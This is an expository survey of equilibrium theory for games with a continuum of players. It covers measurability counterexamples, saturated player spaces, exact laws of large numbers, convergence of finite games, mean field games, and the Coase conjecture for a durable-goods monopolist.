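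Suppose there is an equilibrium with D above zero. The stripes then alternate, and among the players from 0 to any t, those with positive actions outnumber those with negative actions by at most D. A short calculation shows that the distribution of actions is then within D/2 of the uniform distribution. But D is its distance from the uniform distribution, so this is a contradiction.

In equilibrium, D must therefore be zero and the distribution uniform. The bonus then disappears, and every player is indifferent between t and −t. A uniform distribution requires exactly half of the players in every interval to choose the positive action.

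No set of players with a well-defined length contains exactly half of every interval. Such a set would have length 1/2, so non-overlapping intervals with a total length of at most 0.6 could cover it. But the set would fill only half of each interval, so its length would be at most 0.3, which contradicts its length of 1/2. The required assignment is therefore not measurable, and the game has no pure equilibrium. The same problem arose with only two actions in the game where players stand in line and each wants to do the opposite of the majority in front.

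If the players could choose only multiples of 0.01, all those between 0.295 and 0.305 would have the same two best responses, 0.3 and −0.3, so half of them could choose each. With an interval of actions, no two players have the same pair of best responses, so no group can be split this way.

### Finitely many averages

A pure equilibrium would exist if the bonus depended continuously on the mean action instead of the whole distribution. For example, the mean is zero if the players from 0 to about 0.71 choose t and the rest choose −t. If the mean cube also has to be zero, two switching points are enough. Lyapunov's theorem guarantees a solution for any finite list of averages, but matching the entire uniform distribution would require the players to alternate between t and −t infinitely finely.

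Rauh (2003), in *Non-cooperative games with a continuum of players*, proved that a pure equilibrium exists when payoffs depend only on a player's own action and finitely many summary statistics, without assuming that payoffs or the set of actions are convex. The result applies to many models of monopolistic competition. Erik Balder's general model (2002) similarly restricts what payoffs can depend on, but only for players whose action sets are not convex.

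### More groups, not more players

The counterexample depends on each payoff function belonging to only one player. Suppose instead that there are two copies of every player, each with half the weight. If one copy chooses t and the other −t, the distribution is uniform, D is zero and everyone is choosing a best response. The two games have the same distribution of payoff functions, but only the second has a pure equilibrium. He and colleagues note that Khan and Sun published a more difficult pair of this kind in 1999.

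He and colleagues propose a condition called nowhere equivalence, which requires every group of positive size to contain a subgroup that strategies can single out but payoffs alone can't. The original game fails this condition because each player's payoff identifies that player. The game with two copies satisfies it, since the first copies form such a subgroup. He and Sun (2013), in *The Necessity of Nowhere Equivalence*, proved that, for any uncountable compact set of actions, such as an interval, pure equilibria exist in all games with that set exactly when the condition holds.

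One way to satisfy the condition is to replace each player with an interval of identical players, which turns the population from an interval into a square. He et al. point out that this may be inappropriate if the payoffs are meant to capture what is specific to each individual.

Another way to get a pure equilibrium is to keep the same players but assign a size to more groups of them. Mathematicians can extend length to measure a set H that contains half of every interval. The counterexample then has an equilibrium in which each player t chooses t if in H and −t otherwise. But a new game whose payoffs depend on membership of H could bring the problem back.

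Jerome Keisler and Sun proved in 2009 that all continuum games with an uncountable compact action set have pure equilibria if and only if the space of players is saturated. The interval [0, 1] with ordinary length is not saturated, because a countable list of sets generates all its measurable sets, apart from null sets. In a saturated space, no countable list is enough, even for the measurable subsets of any one group of players of positive size. A saturated space need not have more players than [0, 1], because length can be extended to a saturated measure on the same interval.

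Loeb spaces were the first spaces of this kind that game theorists used. They come from nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematics that uses infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. The population consists of N players with weight 1/N each, where N is infinitely large, and Peter Loeb's construction turns these weights into an ordinary atomless measure. Unlike players on an interval, who have no next neighbour, the players in a Loeb space are numbered, so the odd ones can choose t and the even ones −t. Khan and Sun used such a space in 1999 to restore pure equilibria.

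The table assumes continuous payoffs and a compact set of actions.

| Actions | Payoffs depend on the player's own action and on | Pure equilibrium on [0, 1] with length | Pure equilibrium on a saturated space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite or countable | the distribution of actions | always | always |
| An interval | finitely many averages | always | always |
| An interval | the distribution of actions | not always | always |
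| Two | how actions are paired with a trait such as age | not always | always |

The last row includes the game of the players in line. *Large Games with a Bio-Social Typology* proves that saturation is necessary and sufficient there too, if the trait varies continuously across the population.

Earlier work on nowhere equivalence assumed that a countable list of sets generates all the groups that payoffs can identify. Motoki Otsuka removed this assumption in *Regularity properties of distributions of correspondences without countable generation*. He showed that the properties needed for Kakutani's argument, convexity and a closed graph, are still equivalent to nowhere equivalence if one tracks how actions are distributed within each identifiable group. The traits in his existence theorem can be of any kind, even the players' own identities, so payoffs may depend on how actions are spread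 over the individual players.

These theorems show that a suitable assignment exists, but they don't make it easy to describe. A set like H can't be drawn or defined by a simple rule, so it is hard to tell from the equilibrium what any particular player does.

### Tossing a continuum of coins

*The equilibrium properties of obvious strategy profiles in games with many players* (2024) notes that a continuum game always has an equilibrium in randomized strategies. In the counterexample, each player could toss a coin to choose between t and −t, and the average of these lotteries is the uniform distribution. But in that paper, as in Schmeidler's model, the distribution of actions is defined as the average of the players' probabilities, and independent coin tosses by a continuum of players need not produce that distribution.

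The share of heads among n fair coin tosses has a variance of 1/(4n), which goes to zero as n grows. If each player in a continuum tosses a fair coin, we would expect heads to make up exactly half of the population and half of every interval of players. But no set with a length contains exactly half of every interval. So if the law of large numbers held in this form, the set of players who toss heads would have no length, and the share of heads would be undefined.

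Khan, Rath and colleagues describe two further difficulties in *Strategic uncertainty and the ex post Nash property in large games* (2015). The usual probability model for infinitely many coins covers only events that depend on countably many of them, which excludes most statements about the share of heads. Choosing a different model and requiring the coin tosses to be measurable in players and outcomes together, in the ordinary sense, doesn't help either. If almost all pairs of players randomize independently, this requirement means that almost every player's lottery has a certain outcome.

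Yeneng Sun's solution starts from Fubini's theorem, which says that averaging over players first or outcomes first gives the same result. He enlarges the collection of measurable sets of player–outcome pairs enough to allow independent lotteries, while preserving this property. The result, called a Fubini extension, gives an exact law of large numbers. Suppose each player independently tosses a fair coin, with heads scored as 1 and tails as −1. The variance of the average score is the average covariance over all pairs of players. Pairs of different players have covariance zero, and the pairs that match a player with himself form a null set, so the variance is zero. For almost every outcome, the share of heads is therefore exactly one half. An extension rich enough for independent lotteries of every kind exists only if the space of players is saturated, so saturation solves both problems.

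This matters for mixed equilibria because players care about the actual distribution of actions. On a saturated space, Khan, Rath and colleagues proved that any equilibrium in which players are only assigned probabilities over actions corresponds to one in which they randomize independently, and vice versa. They also proved that a profile of independent lotteries is an equilibrium exactly when the resulting actions form a pure equilibrium with probability one.

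In ordinary matching pennies, one player always regrets the result. If two populations of 1,001 players each toss fair coins, the share of heads in each is typically about 1.6 percentage points from one half, and players whose coin picked the worse action would gain about 0.03 by switching. With a continuum, both shares are exactly one half and nobody would gain by switching. The same holds if players' payoffs are subject to independent shocks, since these don't change the distribution of actions either.

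### Payoffs that jump with the aggregate

The theorems so far assume that payoffs are continuous in the aggregate. Without this assumption, a game may have no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. One example is the game in which the council closes a shortcut when half of the drivers head for it. However, some discontinuities in payoffs do not prevent an equilibrium from existing.

Suppose bridge A takes 10 + 20x minutes when a share x of commuters uses it, and its traffic lights fail when x exceeds one half, which adds 10 minutes. If bridge B always takes 20 minutes, x = 1/2 is an equilibrium because both bridges then take 20 minutes. Just above x = 1/2, the time on A jumps from 20 to 30 minutes, but the shortest time available to a commuter stays at 20. If B always takes 25 minutes instead, the shortest time jumps from 20 to 25, and there is no equilibrium because everyone prefers A when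 x is at most one half and B when x is greater.

Balder's theorem covers the first case but not the second. It requires the payoff to take the higher value at a jump, as it does on A at exactly one half. It also requires that the best payoff available to a player never suddenly fall below its value at a nearby aggregate.

Carmona and Podczeck (2013), in *Existence of Nash Equilibrium in games with a measure space of players*, use a weaker condition called continuous security, which generalises Reny's better-reply security. In its version for finitely many players, the condition applies to every list of actions that is not an equilibrium. For each such list, there must be a payoff level for each player that meets two requirements:

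- Each player has fallback actions that secure at least this level, even if everyone's actions change slightly. These fallback actions may depend on the others' behaviour, but only in an upper hemicontinuous way.
- At every nearby list of actions, some player is choosing an action that falls short of the player's own level, and that is not even a mixture of actions that reach it.

The second bridge example fails the same kind of test. When x is close to one half, the best time a commuter can secure is the 25 minutes on B. When x is just below one half, A takes 20 minutes, so no commuter on either bridge takes longer than 25 minutes, even though the situation is not an equilibrium.

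Carmona and Podczeck adapt the condition to games with a continuum of players, where the fallback actions must also vary measurably from player to player. Their theorem yields pure equilibria and allows a few large players alongside the small ones. When payoffs depend on the entire distribution of actions, they still require the players with non-convex action sets to form a "super-atomless" space, which is the same as a saturated space when the population has total size one.

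The theorem applies to James Mirrlees's 1971 model of income tax. The government chooses a tax schedule for a continuum of workers whose abilities it can't observe, and each worker decides how much to earn. It is not obvious that a best schedule exists, since a sequence of ever better schedules might approach one that is worse. The theorem is used to prove that an optimal tax exists in several versions of the problem.

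### Giving every group a size

A richer player space makes more strategy profiles measurable, but it doesn't fully answer Shapley's objection that players choosing freely may still produce a non-measurable profile. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every set of players a size, but they give up countable additivity, so the sizes of infinitely many non-overlapping groups may not add up to the size of the groups combined.

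For example, the players can be the numbers 1, 2, 3, and so on, and the size of a group can be its long-run frequency, so that the even numbers have size one half. Each player then has size zero, although all of them together have size one.

If the measure on players is only finitely additive, even very simple games can lack an exact equilibrium. Suppose that player k gains 1/k − s by choosing 1 instead of 0, where s is the share of players who choose 1. If s is zero, everyone prefers 1, so s should be one. If s is positive, everyone except the finitely many players with 1/k of at least s prefers 0, so s should be zero. The closed-graph step of the existence proof fails because each player eventually prefers 1 as s falls to zero, but at every positive s almost all players still prefer 0. With a countably additive measure, the share of players who still prefer 0 would have to shrink to zero.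 Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite a proof by Khan, Lei Qiao, Kali Rath and Sun that all such games have equilibria exactly when the measure is countably additive.

The game does have approximate equilibria. If everyone chooses 0, player k could gain only 1/k by switching, so only the first 99 players could gain more than 0.01. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prefer to attribute the error to players' beliefs. In an ε-estimated equilibrium, almost every player chooses an exact best response to a belief about the distribution of actions, and that belief is within ε of one that fits what the player can know. If everyone chooses 0 but believes that s is 0.01, every player from number 100 on is choosing a best response. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, such an equilibrium exists for every positive ε.

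Players may have very limited information. In a self-confirming equilibrium, for example, a commuter who always takes bridge A and observes only the traffic there may wrongly believe that bridge B is jammed and never find out. The definition also includes an equilibrium concept in which players see only what their peers do, and another in which they consider only a fixed set of possible distributions and believe whichever fits best, even if none of them is right.

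*All Games Have Equilibria* also applies finite additivity to the players' lotteries. Its main theorem holds for every game with bounded payoffs and any set of players, including the game with players 1, 2, 3, and so on. Any equilibrium of that game is strange, because the expected share of players who choose 1 differs from the average of the players' own probabilities of choosing 1. If the expected share is zero, every player chooses 1 with certainty. If it is positive, all but finitely many players choose 0 with certainty. This is possible because, under finite additivity, the probabilities of the individual choices do not determine the probabilities of events that involve infinitely many players.

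Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe say they don't yet fully understand how their theorem relates to Schmeidler's model. They report a preliminary result for Mas-Colell's version, in which an equilibrium is a joint distribution of types and actions. If all but an arbitrarily small share of players have types close to a compact set, a countably additive equilibrium distribution exists. A finitely additive distribution is then an equilibrium exactly when some countably additive equilibrium gives every continuous function the same average.

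They conjecture that the different ways of extending a countably additive population measure to all sets of players produce the different finitely additive equilibria that continuous functions can't distinguish, each as an exact equilibrium. They have also begun to study populations in which social media software shows each person a different selection of what others are doing, but have not yet published results on these.

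## When does the continuum game describe a large finite game?

Every real population is finite, so economists who model one as a continuum need the continuum game to have similar equilibria to the finite game. A continuum game can lack an equilibrium that persists in finite games however many players they have, such as the one in which every villager gives exactly 2 for the well. It can also have equilibria that the finite games lack. If payoffs are continuous, the first problem is rare but the second is common.

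Theorists compare games of different sizes, finite or not, by the joint distribution of types and actions, which is the share of players who have each combination of the two, as in Mas-Colell's table for the two bridges. Finite games converge to a continuum game if the number of players goes to infinity and the distribution of types approaches that of the continuum game. Their equilibria converge if the joint distributions of types and actions also converge.

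### What happens to equilibria as the population grows

Green (1984), in *Continuum and Finite-Player Noncooperative Models of Competition*, defined this convergence precisely and gave conditions under which a limit of equilibria of finite games is an equilibrium of the continuum game. He derived these conditions from general conditions under which the equilibrium correspondence, which assigns to each game its set of equilibria, has a closed graph.

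Suppose that in an equilibrium with n players, a player with payoff function u chooses a, and the distribution of actions is τₙ. Switching to b would move a weight of 1/n from a to b and change the distribution to τₙ′. Since she doesn't want to switch, u(a, τₙ) ≥ u(b, τₙ′). As n grows, both distributions converge to the same limit τ. If u is continuous, then u(a, τ) ≥ u(b, τ), so a is also a best response to τ in the continuum game.

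If the payoff functions change as the population grows, however, it isn't enough for each of them to be continuous. Suppose that each of n villagers values the well at 4, that nobody gets a refund, and that the chance of getting the well rises evenly from 0 to 1 as total gifts rise from 2n − 2 to 2n. If everyone gives 2, a villager who keeps back x of her gift lowers the chance by x/2. This lowers her expected benefit by 2x but saves her only x, so everyone giving 2 is an equilibrium at every n. But the chance rises over a range of mean gifts only 2/n wide, so payoffs get steeper in the mean gift as fast as each villager's influence on it shrinks. In the limit, the chance jumps from 0 to 1 at a mean gift of 2, and a villager in the continuum does best to give nothing because her gift doesn't affect the mean.

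Equicontinuity rules this out. It requires that for every ε there is a δ, the same for all players and all the games, such that changing the aggregate by less than δ never changes a payoff by more than ε. For example, the chance of getting the well might rise from 0 to 1 as the mean gift goes from 1 to 2, whatever the size of the village. Giving one more unit is then worth at most 4/n to a villager, so in any village of more than four people nobody gives anything, just as in the continuum.

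Housman (1988), in *Infinite Player Noncooperative Games and the Continuity of the Nash Equilibrium Correspondence*, proved that the equilibrium correspondence is upper hemicontinuous and nearly lower hemicontinuous for equicontinuous games that also meet a convexity condition. Upper hemicontinuity means that limits of equilibria are equilibria of the limit game. Lower hemicontinuity means that every equilibrium of the limit game is a limit of equilibria of the games that approach it.

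Machado, Mazanti and Pfeiffer (2025), in *From Nash to Cournot–Nash Equilibria via Γ-Convergence*, need less continuity for a special class of games. Each player's cost is the sum of an individual cost, which depends on her type and action, and an average of interaction costs, each of which depends on her action and one other player's action. The interaction costs must be continuous and bounded, but the individual cost may be discontinuous or even infinite. For example, someone leaving a metro station can only take paths that start where she is, so all other paths have an infinite cost for her. These games have a potential, a single function that changes in proportion to a player's cost whenever that player switches actions. As the population grows, the potentials converge to a potential for the continuum game, whose critical points are exactly its equilibria. They use this to prove that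 every limit of finite equilibria is an equilibrium of the continuum game, including limits of equilibria that don't minimise the potential.

### A game that pays everyone the average

Consider a game in which each player chooses 0 or 1 and everyone's payoff is the average choice. With n players, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 1, but with a continuum of players, every profile is an equilibrium. The same is true if players can choose any number from 0 to 1.

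If everyone picks 0 instead, they all get 0, but this is still a 1/n-equilibrium, a profile in which no player can gain more than 1/n by deviating. In fact every profile is a 1/n-equilibrium, since a player who picks a could gain only (1 − a)/n. Carmona and Podczeck use this game to show that approximate equilibria are not always appealing.

A gain of a millionth matters here only because nothing else distinguishes a player's options. Suppose that picking a also lowers the player's payoff by 0.001a. With fewer than 1,000 players, the gain from a player's effect on the average exceeds this loss, so everyone picks 1. With more than 1,000, everyone picks 0. The continuum game now has only one equilibrium, in which almost everyone picks 0, so it describes the larger populations correctly but not the smaller ones. The number of players needed depends on how strongly a player's action affects their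 payoff directly, rather than through the average.

Barlo and Carmona find the same loss of incentives in other continuum games. In their version of Cournot's market with identical firms, any profile that yields zero profits is an equilibrium, whereas finite markets have only symmetric equilibria. They also consider a finite game in which k people share each role and one of them is chosen at random to play. For every finite k, a profile is an equilibrium exactly when the average choices in the roles form an equilibrium of the original game. With a continuum of people in each role, every profile is an equilibrium. Their strategic equilibrium, in which each player imagines having a small weight, removes the extra equilibria in both cases. In the game where everyone's payoff is the average choice, it leaves only the profile in which almost everyone picks 1.

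### What approximate equilibria can tell us

Carmona (2003), in *Nash and Limit Equilibria of Games with a Continuum of Players*, proved that a profile on [0, 1] is an equilibrium of the continuum game if and only if it is an approximate equilibrium in a sequence of ever larger finite games. The players in each finite game are a finite subset of the continuum, with nearly the same distribution of types and actions as the whole population. The profile is an ε-equilibrium of each game, meaning that at most a fraction ε of the players can gain more than ε by changing their actions, and ε goes to zero along the sequence.

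The choice of players matters because an equilibrium of a continuum game requires only almost every player to best respond, and any finite set of players has measure zero. If all the players with rational labels made a bad choice, the profile would still be an equilibrium of the continuum game, but it would be far from an equilibrium of a finite game among those players. When payoffs are equicontinuous, we can change the choices of a set of players of measure zero so that the profile becomes an approximate equilibrium in every sequence of similar finite games.

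Because approximate equilibria can differ so much from exact ones, Carmona also defined a limit equilibrium, which must be a limit of exact equilibria of finite games. In the game where each player's payoff is the average action, the only limit equilibrium has almost everyone choosing 1. If there are finitely many actions, every strict equilibrium, in which almost all players strictly prefer their own action to any other, is a limit equilibrium. A strict preference can persist in a large finite game because a player's own effect on the aggregate eventually becomes too small to reverse it.

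Ehud Kalai's 2004 work on large robust games starts from exact equilibria of finite games instead. He considered games in which players have private information, there are finitely many types and actions, and payoffs are equicontinuous. In any equilibrium of such a game with many players, pure or mixed, it is very likely that no player could gain more than a small amount by changing their action after seeing everyone's types and actions. The probability of an exception falls exponentially with the number of players. The equilibrium is therefore robust to many details of the rules, such as whether everyone moves at once or some players see others' choices first. Large games of this kind also have approximate equilibria in pure strategies as a consequence.

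Players may still need a way to reach a continuum equilibrium without coordinating. Chen, Wu and Xu (2025), in *The equilibrium properties of direct strategy profiles in games with many players*, give an example in which a narrow road takes 2x hours when a share x of drivers uses it, and a wide road takes 1 − x. With a continuum of drivers, a third take the narrow road in equilibrium and both roads take 2/3 of an hour. Every driver is then indifferent, so the equilibrium doesn't determine which road any particular driver takes. If each of n drivers instead takes the narrow road with probability 1/3, independently of the others, the expected time is (2n + 4)/(3n) hours on the narrow road and (2n + 1)/(3n) on the wide one. The wide road is 1/n hours faster, but a driver who switched to always taking it would save only 1/(3n) hours on average.

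This is the gain before the drivers make their random choices. Afterwards, the share on the narrow road typically differs from 1/3 by about 0.47/√n, which makes the two travel times differ by about 1.4/√n hours. With 10,000 drivers, the expected gain from always taking the wide road is about a tenth of a second, but once everyone has chosen, the travel times typically differ by about 50 seconds. Chen and colleagues proved that both errors, before and after the random choices, vanish as the population grows, under a condition that roughly means similar players use similar strategies. This condition holds whenever there are finitely many types of player.

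### Exact equilibria in nearby games

An approximate equilibrium may have no exact equilibrium nearby. For example, the game of conformists and contrarians has no exact pure equilibrium, although an even split is an approximate one.

A slight difference in tastes fixes this. Suppose that half of the conformists and half of the contrarians get an extra 0.001 for choosing heads, and the rest get it for choosing tails. If everyone follows this small preference, the population splits evenly. Each player still sees a slight imbalance among the others, because their own choice isn't counted, but with a thousand players this is worth only 0.0005, so nobody switches. With 100 players it is worth about 0.005, and some players would switch.

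Carmona and Podczeck turned this idea into a general theorem. They assume that payoffs are twice differentiable and depend on the others' actions only through finitely many averages. They also assume that best responses lie in the interior of the action set and that players' payoff functions are not too dissimilar. Then, for every continuum game in an open and dense set, if a sequence of finite games converges to it, those games have a strict pure equilibrium once the population is large enough.

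Each continuum game in this set has an equilibrium where every type has a unique best response that varies smoothly with the aggregate, and where the aggregate response crosses the diagonal rather than just touching it. A small change to the continuum game therefore moves the crossing slightly but doesn't remove it. In a finite game, each player also faces a slightly different aggregate, so extending the argument to finite games requires a fixed-point theorem.

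They also prove that every equilibrium of every continuum game in their model is a limit of strict pure equilibria of finite games. Their model excludes the game that pays everyone the average, where finite populations always choose 1, because its players are indifferent in the continuum even between the endpoints 0 and 1. But a similar result holds for that game if the finite games may have slightly different payoffs. Suppose that each of n players gets the average minus (a − 1/2)²/√n, where a is the player's own number. The best choice is 1/2 + 1/(2√n), or 0.505 with 10,000 players. As n grows, the payoffs approach those of the original game, and the strict equilibrium approaches everyone choosing 1/2. We could replace 1/2 with any other number.

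The theorem shows only that some sequence of finite games has equilibria that approach a given equilibrium of the continuum game. These are usually not the games we get by picking finitely many players from the continuum and keeping their payoffs. So no equilibrium in the model exists merely because the population is infinite. But whether a particular large population has a similar equilibrium can depend on payoff differences too small to appear in the continuum game.

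### Measuring the gap in traffic

Congestion games are easier because the continuum equilibrium is usually unique. Milchtaich replaced each player of a finite crowding game with m copies, each with 1/m of the original weight. He proved that as m grows, the sets of equilibria almost always shrink to a single point, the equilibrium of the continuum game.

Suppose two bridges, A and B, each take 10 + 20x minutes to cross when they carry a share x of the traffic. Ann dislikes B as much as one extra minute of travel, and Bob dislikes A equally. If they are the only two commuters, each taking the preferred bridge is an equilibrium, but so is the reverse. In the reverse case, Ann stays on B because switching would put both of them on A for 30 minutes. With m commuters like Ann and m like Bob, one who switches to A adds only 10/m minutes to its crossing time, so the reverse arrangement stops being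 an equilibrium when m exceeds 10. The only equilibrium is then for everyone to take their preferred bridge.

In other traffic models, a finite number of companies each divide a fleet among the roads. Each company takes into account that sending another truck over a bridge also slows its own trucks there. In the earlier example, where bridge A takes 10 + 20x minutes and bridge B takes 15 + 20(1 − x), the share on A is 1/2 + n/(8(n + 1)) if n companies of equal size control all the traffic.

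| Companies | Share on bridge A | Distance from the continuum equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 0.6136 | 0.0114 |
| 100 | 0.6238 | 0.0012 |
| Continuum of drivers | 0.6250 | 0 |

With one company, the share on A minimises the total travel time. As the number of companies n grows and each gets smaller, each ignores more of the delay it causes, and the distance from the continuum equilibrium shrinks like 1/n. Output converges in a similar way in Novshek's Cournot markets with U-shaped costs.

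Jacquot and Wan's *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* (2018) derives explicit bounds on this distance for any number of parallel roads and for players who differ in their preferences and in how they are allowed to divide their traffic. If the cost of each road is convex and strictly increasing, and players care only about congestion, the total traffic on each road converges. If players also have strongly concave preferences over how they divide their traffic, each player's own division converges too. The bounds are useful in practice because the equilibrium of an approximating finite game can be easier to compute than the continuum equilibrium.

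### Mean field games

In a mean field game, each player controls a state, such as a position or a stock of wealth, that changes over time and is usually subject to random shocks. Payoffs depend on the distribution of states across the population. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and independently Minyi Huang, Peter Caines and Roland Malhamé, introduced these games in the mid-2000s because the equations for n players quickly become unmanageable as n grows. In a mean field equilibrium, each player takes the future path of the distribution as given and responds optimally, and the players' responses together produce that path.

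Huang, Caines and Malhamé showed that if n players use the strategies from a mean field equilibrium, each can gain only on the order of 1/√n by deviating. This is larger than the 1/(3n) in the example with two roads, where travel times are linear and random errors in the traffic cancel on average. Most later results also bound the average gain, so a few players, such as one very rich trader in a game about wealth, might still gain a lot by deviating. Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, give conditions under which the gains go to zero uniformly, whatever a player's initial state. Under weaker and more common conditions, they prove the same for all players whose initial state is in a region that expands as n grows.

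Limits of exact equilibria are harder to characterise when players can observe one another's states. If others react to one player's deviation, it can affect the distribution far more than a weight of 1/n suggests. Lacker (2018), in *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game*, showed that, on average, few players can have this much influence at the same time, an idea similar to the one behind the bound on the number of pivotal players. He used it to prove that every limit of equilibria is a weak mean field equilibrium, in which the path of the distribution may itself be random. The proof assumes that payoffs are bounded and continuous, that a convexity condition holds, and that each player's state receives independent random shocks. By contrast, *Discrete Mean Field Games* (2019) proves convergence for strategies that depend only on a player's own state, and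 shows that convergence can fail when players also respond to the states of others.

Lacker also proved a partial converse, that a mean field equilibrium is a limit of approximate equilibria of finite games if the path of the distribution isn't random. He left open whether this is true of all weak equilibria. Some of them put positive probability on paths that are not equilibria on their own, which can't happen in games played once.

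### Equilibria that disappear in finite games

A limit of approximate equilibria need not be a limit of exact ones. Nutz, San Martin and Tan (2018), in *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit*, studied a game in which depositors decide when to withdraw money from a bank. Each depositor has private signals about the bank's safety, and each withdrawal makes the others more likely to withdraw.

Suppose, in a version with a single date, that 10% of depositors always withdraw and 10% never do. Each of the others withdraws if the share of all depositors who withdraw reaches a personal threshold, and the thresholds are evenly spread between 30% and 70%. With a continuum of depositors, there are three equilibria, in which 10%, 50% and 90% withdraw.

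Now suppose there are 1,000 depositors whose types are independent draws from this distribution. If k people withdraw, each of them sees k − 1 others withdrawing, while everyone who stays sees k. An equilibrium therefore requires that no one's threshold falls in the gap above (k − 1)/1,000 and up to k/1,000, because that person would want to stay if she withdrew and to withdraw if she stayed. It also requires that exactly k people have thresholds below the gap. Near the middle equilibrium, each gap contains two people on average and is empty with a probability of only about e⁻², or 0.135. Under both conditions, the expected number of pure equilibria near 50% is also about 0.135, so there are none at least 86% of the time.

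The equilibria at 10% and 90% don't have this problem. Let D(k) be the number of people willing to withdraw when k others do, minus k. In an equilibrium with k withdrawals, D falls from 1 to 0 between k − 1 and k. When k rises by one, D can rise by any amount but can fall by at most one. Near 10% and 90%, D goes from positive to negative as k rises, so it must fall from 1 to 0 at some point. Near 50%, D goes from negative to positive, so it may never fall from 1 to 0 there.

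Nutz and colleagues proved that stable equilibria are limits of equilibria of finite games, and that middle equilibria are not if enough people are near their threshold. A middle equilibrium can then appear only as one possible outcome in a random limit, with a probability that shrinks as more people are near their threshold. If the mean field game has a unique equilibrium, every sequence of finite-game equilibria converges to it.

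There is also a borderline case, in which the aggregate response touches the diagonal without crossing it. Suppose that each depositor is alarmed with probability one half, that alarmed depositors always withdraw, and that the rest withdraw if more than half of the population does. In the continuum, exactly half are alarmed, and there is an equilibrium in which only they withdraw. In a large finite population, the alarmed share is at most half about half the time. In the equilibrium with the fewest withdrawals, only the alarmed depositors withdraw when their share is at most half, and everyone withdraws when it is larger. As the population grows, the share who withdraw in this equilibrium therefore converges to a lottery between one half and one. Borderline cases like this are rare, because an arbitrarily small shift in the signals can remove them, whereas small shifts don't remove equilibria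 of the middle kind.

### Letting noise choose

If payoffs jump, equilibria of finite games can also converge to something that is not an equilibrium. The following is a special case of an example in Graber (2025), *A "Trembling Hand Perfect" Equilibrium for a Certain Class of Mean Field Games*. Suppose 2,000 people stand at position 2 on a line and 1,000 at position −2. Each person does best to move one step to the left if the average final position of the others is below zero, and to stay otherwise.

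In one equilibrium everyone stays, and in another everyone moves. In a third, the people at 2 move to 1 and the people at −2 stay, so the final positions add up to zero. Someone at 1 sees the others add up to −1 and is right to have moved, while someone at −2 sees them add up to 2 and is right to have stayed. The same is true in larger populations with these proportions. With a continuum, everyone sees an average of zero, so everyone should stay, and the third equilibrium disappears. Graber shows that such cases can't occur if the aggregate that players respond to is a continuous and bounded function of the distribution.

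That still leaves two equilibria, and both are limits of finite ones. To choose between them, Graber adapts the economist Reinhard Selten's idea of a trembling hand, which keeps only equilibria that survive small mistakes. Each player follows the best response, but small random shocks disturb their movements, and the size of the shocks then goes to zero. For a class of mean field games, he connects this to the entropy solution of a transport equation, a standard way of choosing one solution when several exist. In the example, everyone moves in the entropy solution if the average starting position is below 1/2 and stays if it is above. The average here is 2/3, so everyone stays.

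Graber acknowledges that this criterion is a modelling choice. Nutz and colleagues cite a study of another mean field game with several equilibria, in which different methods of selecting an equilibrium led to different results.

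## Why can a continuum and a large finite population give opposite answers in games played over time?

In a game played once, nobody can react to what another player did, so a single player's influence usually fades as the population grows. In a game played over time, others may see what a player did and respond. The size of their response depends on their strategies, not on that player's weight, so it need not shrink as the population grows. In a continuum game, players normally respond only to the aggregate, which one player cannot change, so nobody reacts to a single player's deviation.

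### A single free-rider

Iijima and Oyama (2025), in *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics*, give an example with a population of N people. People leave one at a time, after an average stay of one unit of time, and a newcomer replaces each of them. On arrival, each person makes a permanent choice to contribute to a public good or to free-ride. At every moment, each person's payoff is the share of the population that contributes, minus a cost c for contributors. People discount the future at rate r.

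Suppose newcomers contribute only if they see that everyone else does, and let c be 0.3 and r be 0.5. On a scale where a stay among contributors is worth 1, a contributor gets 0.7. A newcomer who free-rides saves the 0.3, but everyone who arrives after her sees a free-rider and free-rides too. The share of contributors then decays like e⁻ᵗ, and its discounted average over her stay is (1 + r)/(2 + r), or 0.6, which is less than the 0.7 she would get by contributing. The same calculation holds for four people or a billion, and in large populations contributing is better whenever c is below 1/(2 + r).

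With a continuum of people, one free-rider doesn't change the share of contributors, so newcomers still see everyone contributing. She gets 1 instead of 0.7 by free-riding. Anyone else would gain as much by doing the same, so nobody contributes in equilibrium.

### A seller who competes with herself

The best-known case is the monopolist who sells a durable good, such as land. Suppose each buyer wants one plot, equal numbers of buyers value a plot at 100, 85, 80 and 50, and the plots cost the seller nothing. If she could sell only once at a single price, she would charge 80 and earn 240 for every four buyers, who together value the plots at 315.

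Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a seller who can keep making offers can't hold out for 80. Once everyone who values a plot at 80 or more has bought, only the buyers at 50 remain, and she will want to cut the price to 50 to sell to them. The higher-value buyers foresee this and wait. If the price will be 50 next period and buyers value a gain then at 99% of the same gain now, a buyer with value 80 will pay at most 80 − 0.99 × 30 = 50.3 today. The more often the seller can change her price, the smaller this premium over 50 becomes.

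Faruk Gul, Hugo Sonnenschein and Robert Wilson proved Coase's conjecture in 1986 for a continuum of buyers and an infinite horizon. In the example, the price starts close to 50 and the seller earns about 200 per four buyers, less than if she could commit to a price of 80. But Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere showed that if the lowest buyer value is no higher than the seller's cost, other equilibria can give her as much as the single-price profit.

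### Why a few buyers give in

The answer reverses if there are exactly four buyers. *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Discrete Demand* (Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski, 1989) gives an equilibrium in which the seller always charges the highest value among the buyers who remain. She charges 100 until the buyer with that value has bought, then 85, then 80, then 50. Economists call this the Pacman strategy, after the video game, because the seller eats her way down the demand curve.

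With finitely many buyers, each buys as soon as the price is no higher than her value. Waiting can't help her, because the price won't fall below her value until she has bought. In a continuum, one buyer's refusal doesn't change the seller's sales, so the price still falls on schedule and she can buy at the lower price.

The seller must also be willing to carry out the threat. Suppose the buyer with value 85 refuses to buy at 85. If the seller cuts the price to 80, she sells to that buyer and the next one immediately. If she holds at 85, she gains 5 on one sale but delays sales worth 80 and 50 by one period. Holding is worthwhile only if a one-period delay reduces the value of a payment by no more than about 4%. If the reduction is 3%, the seller earns about 303 in present value, and as it goes to zero, her earnings approach the full 315.

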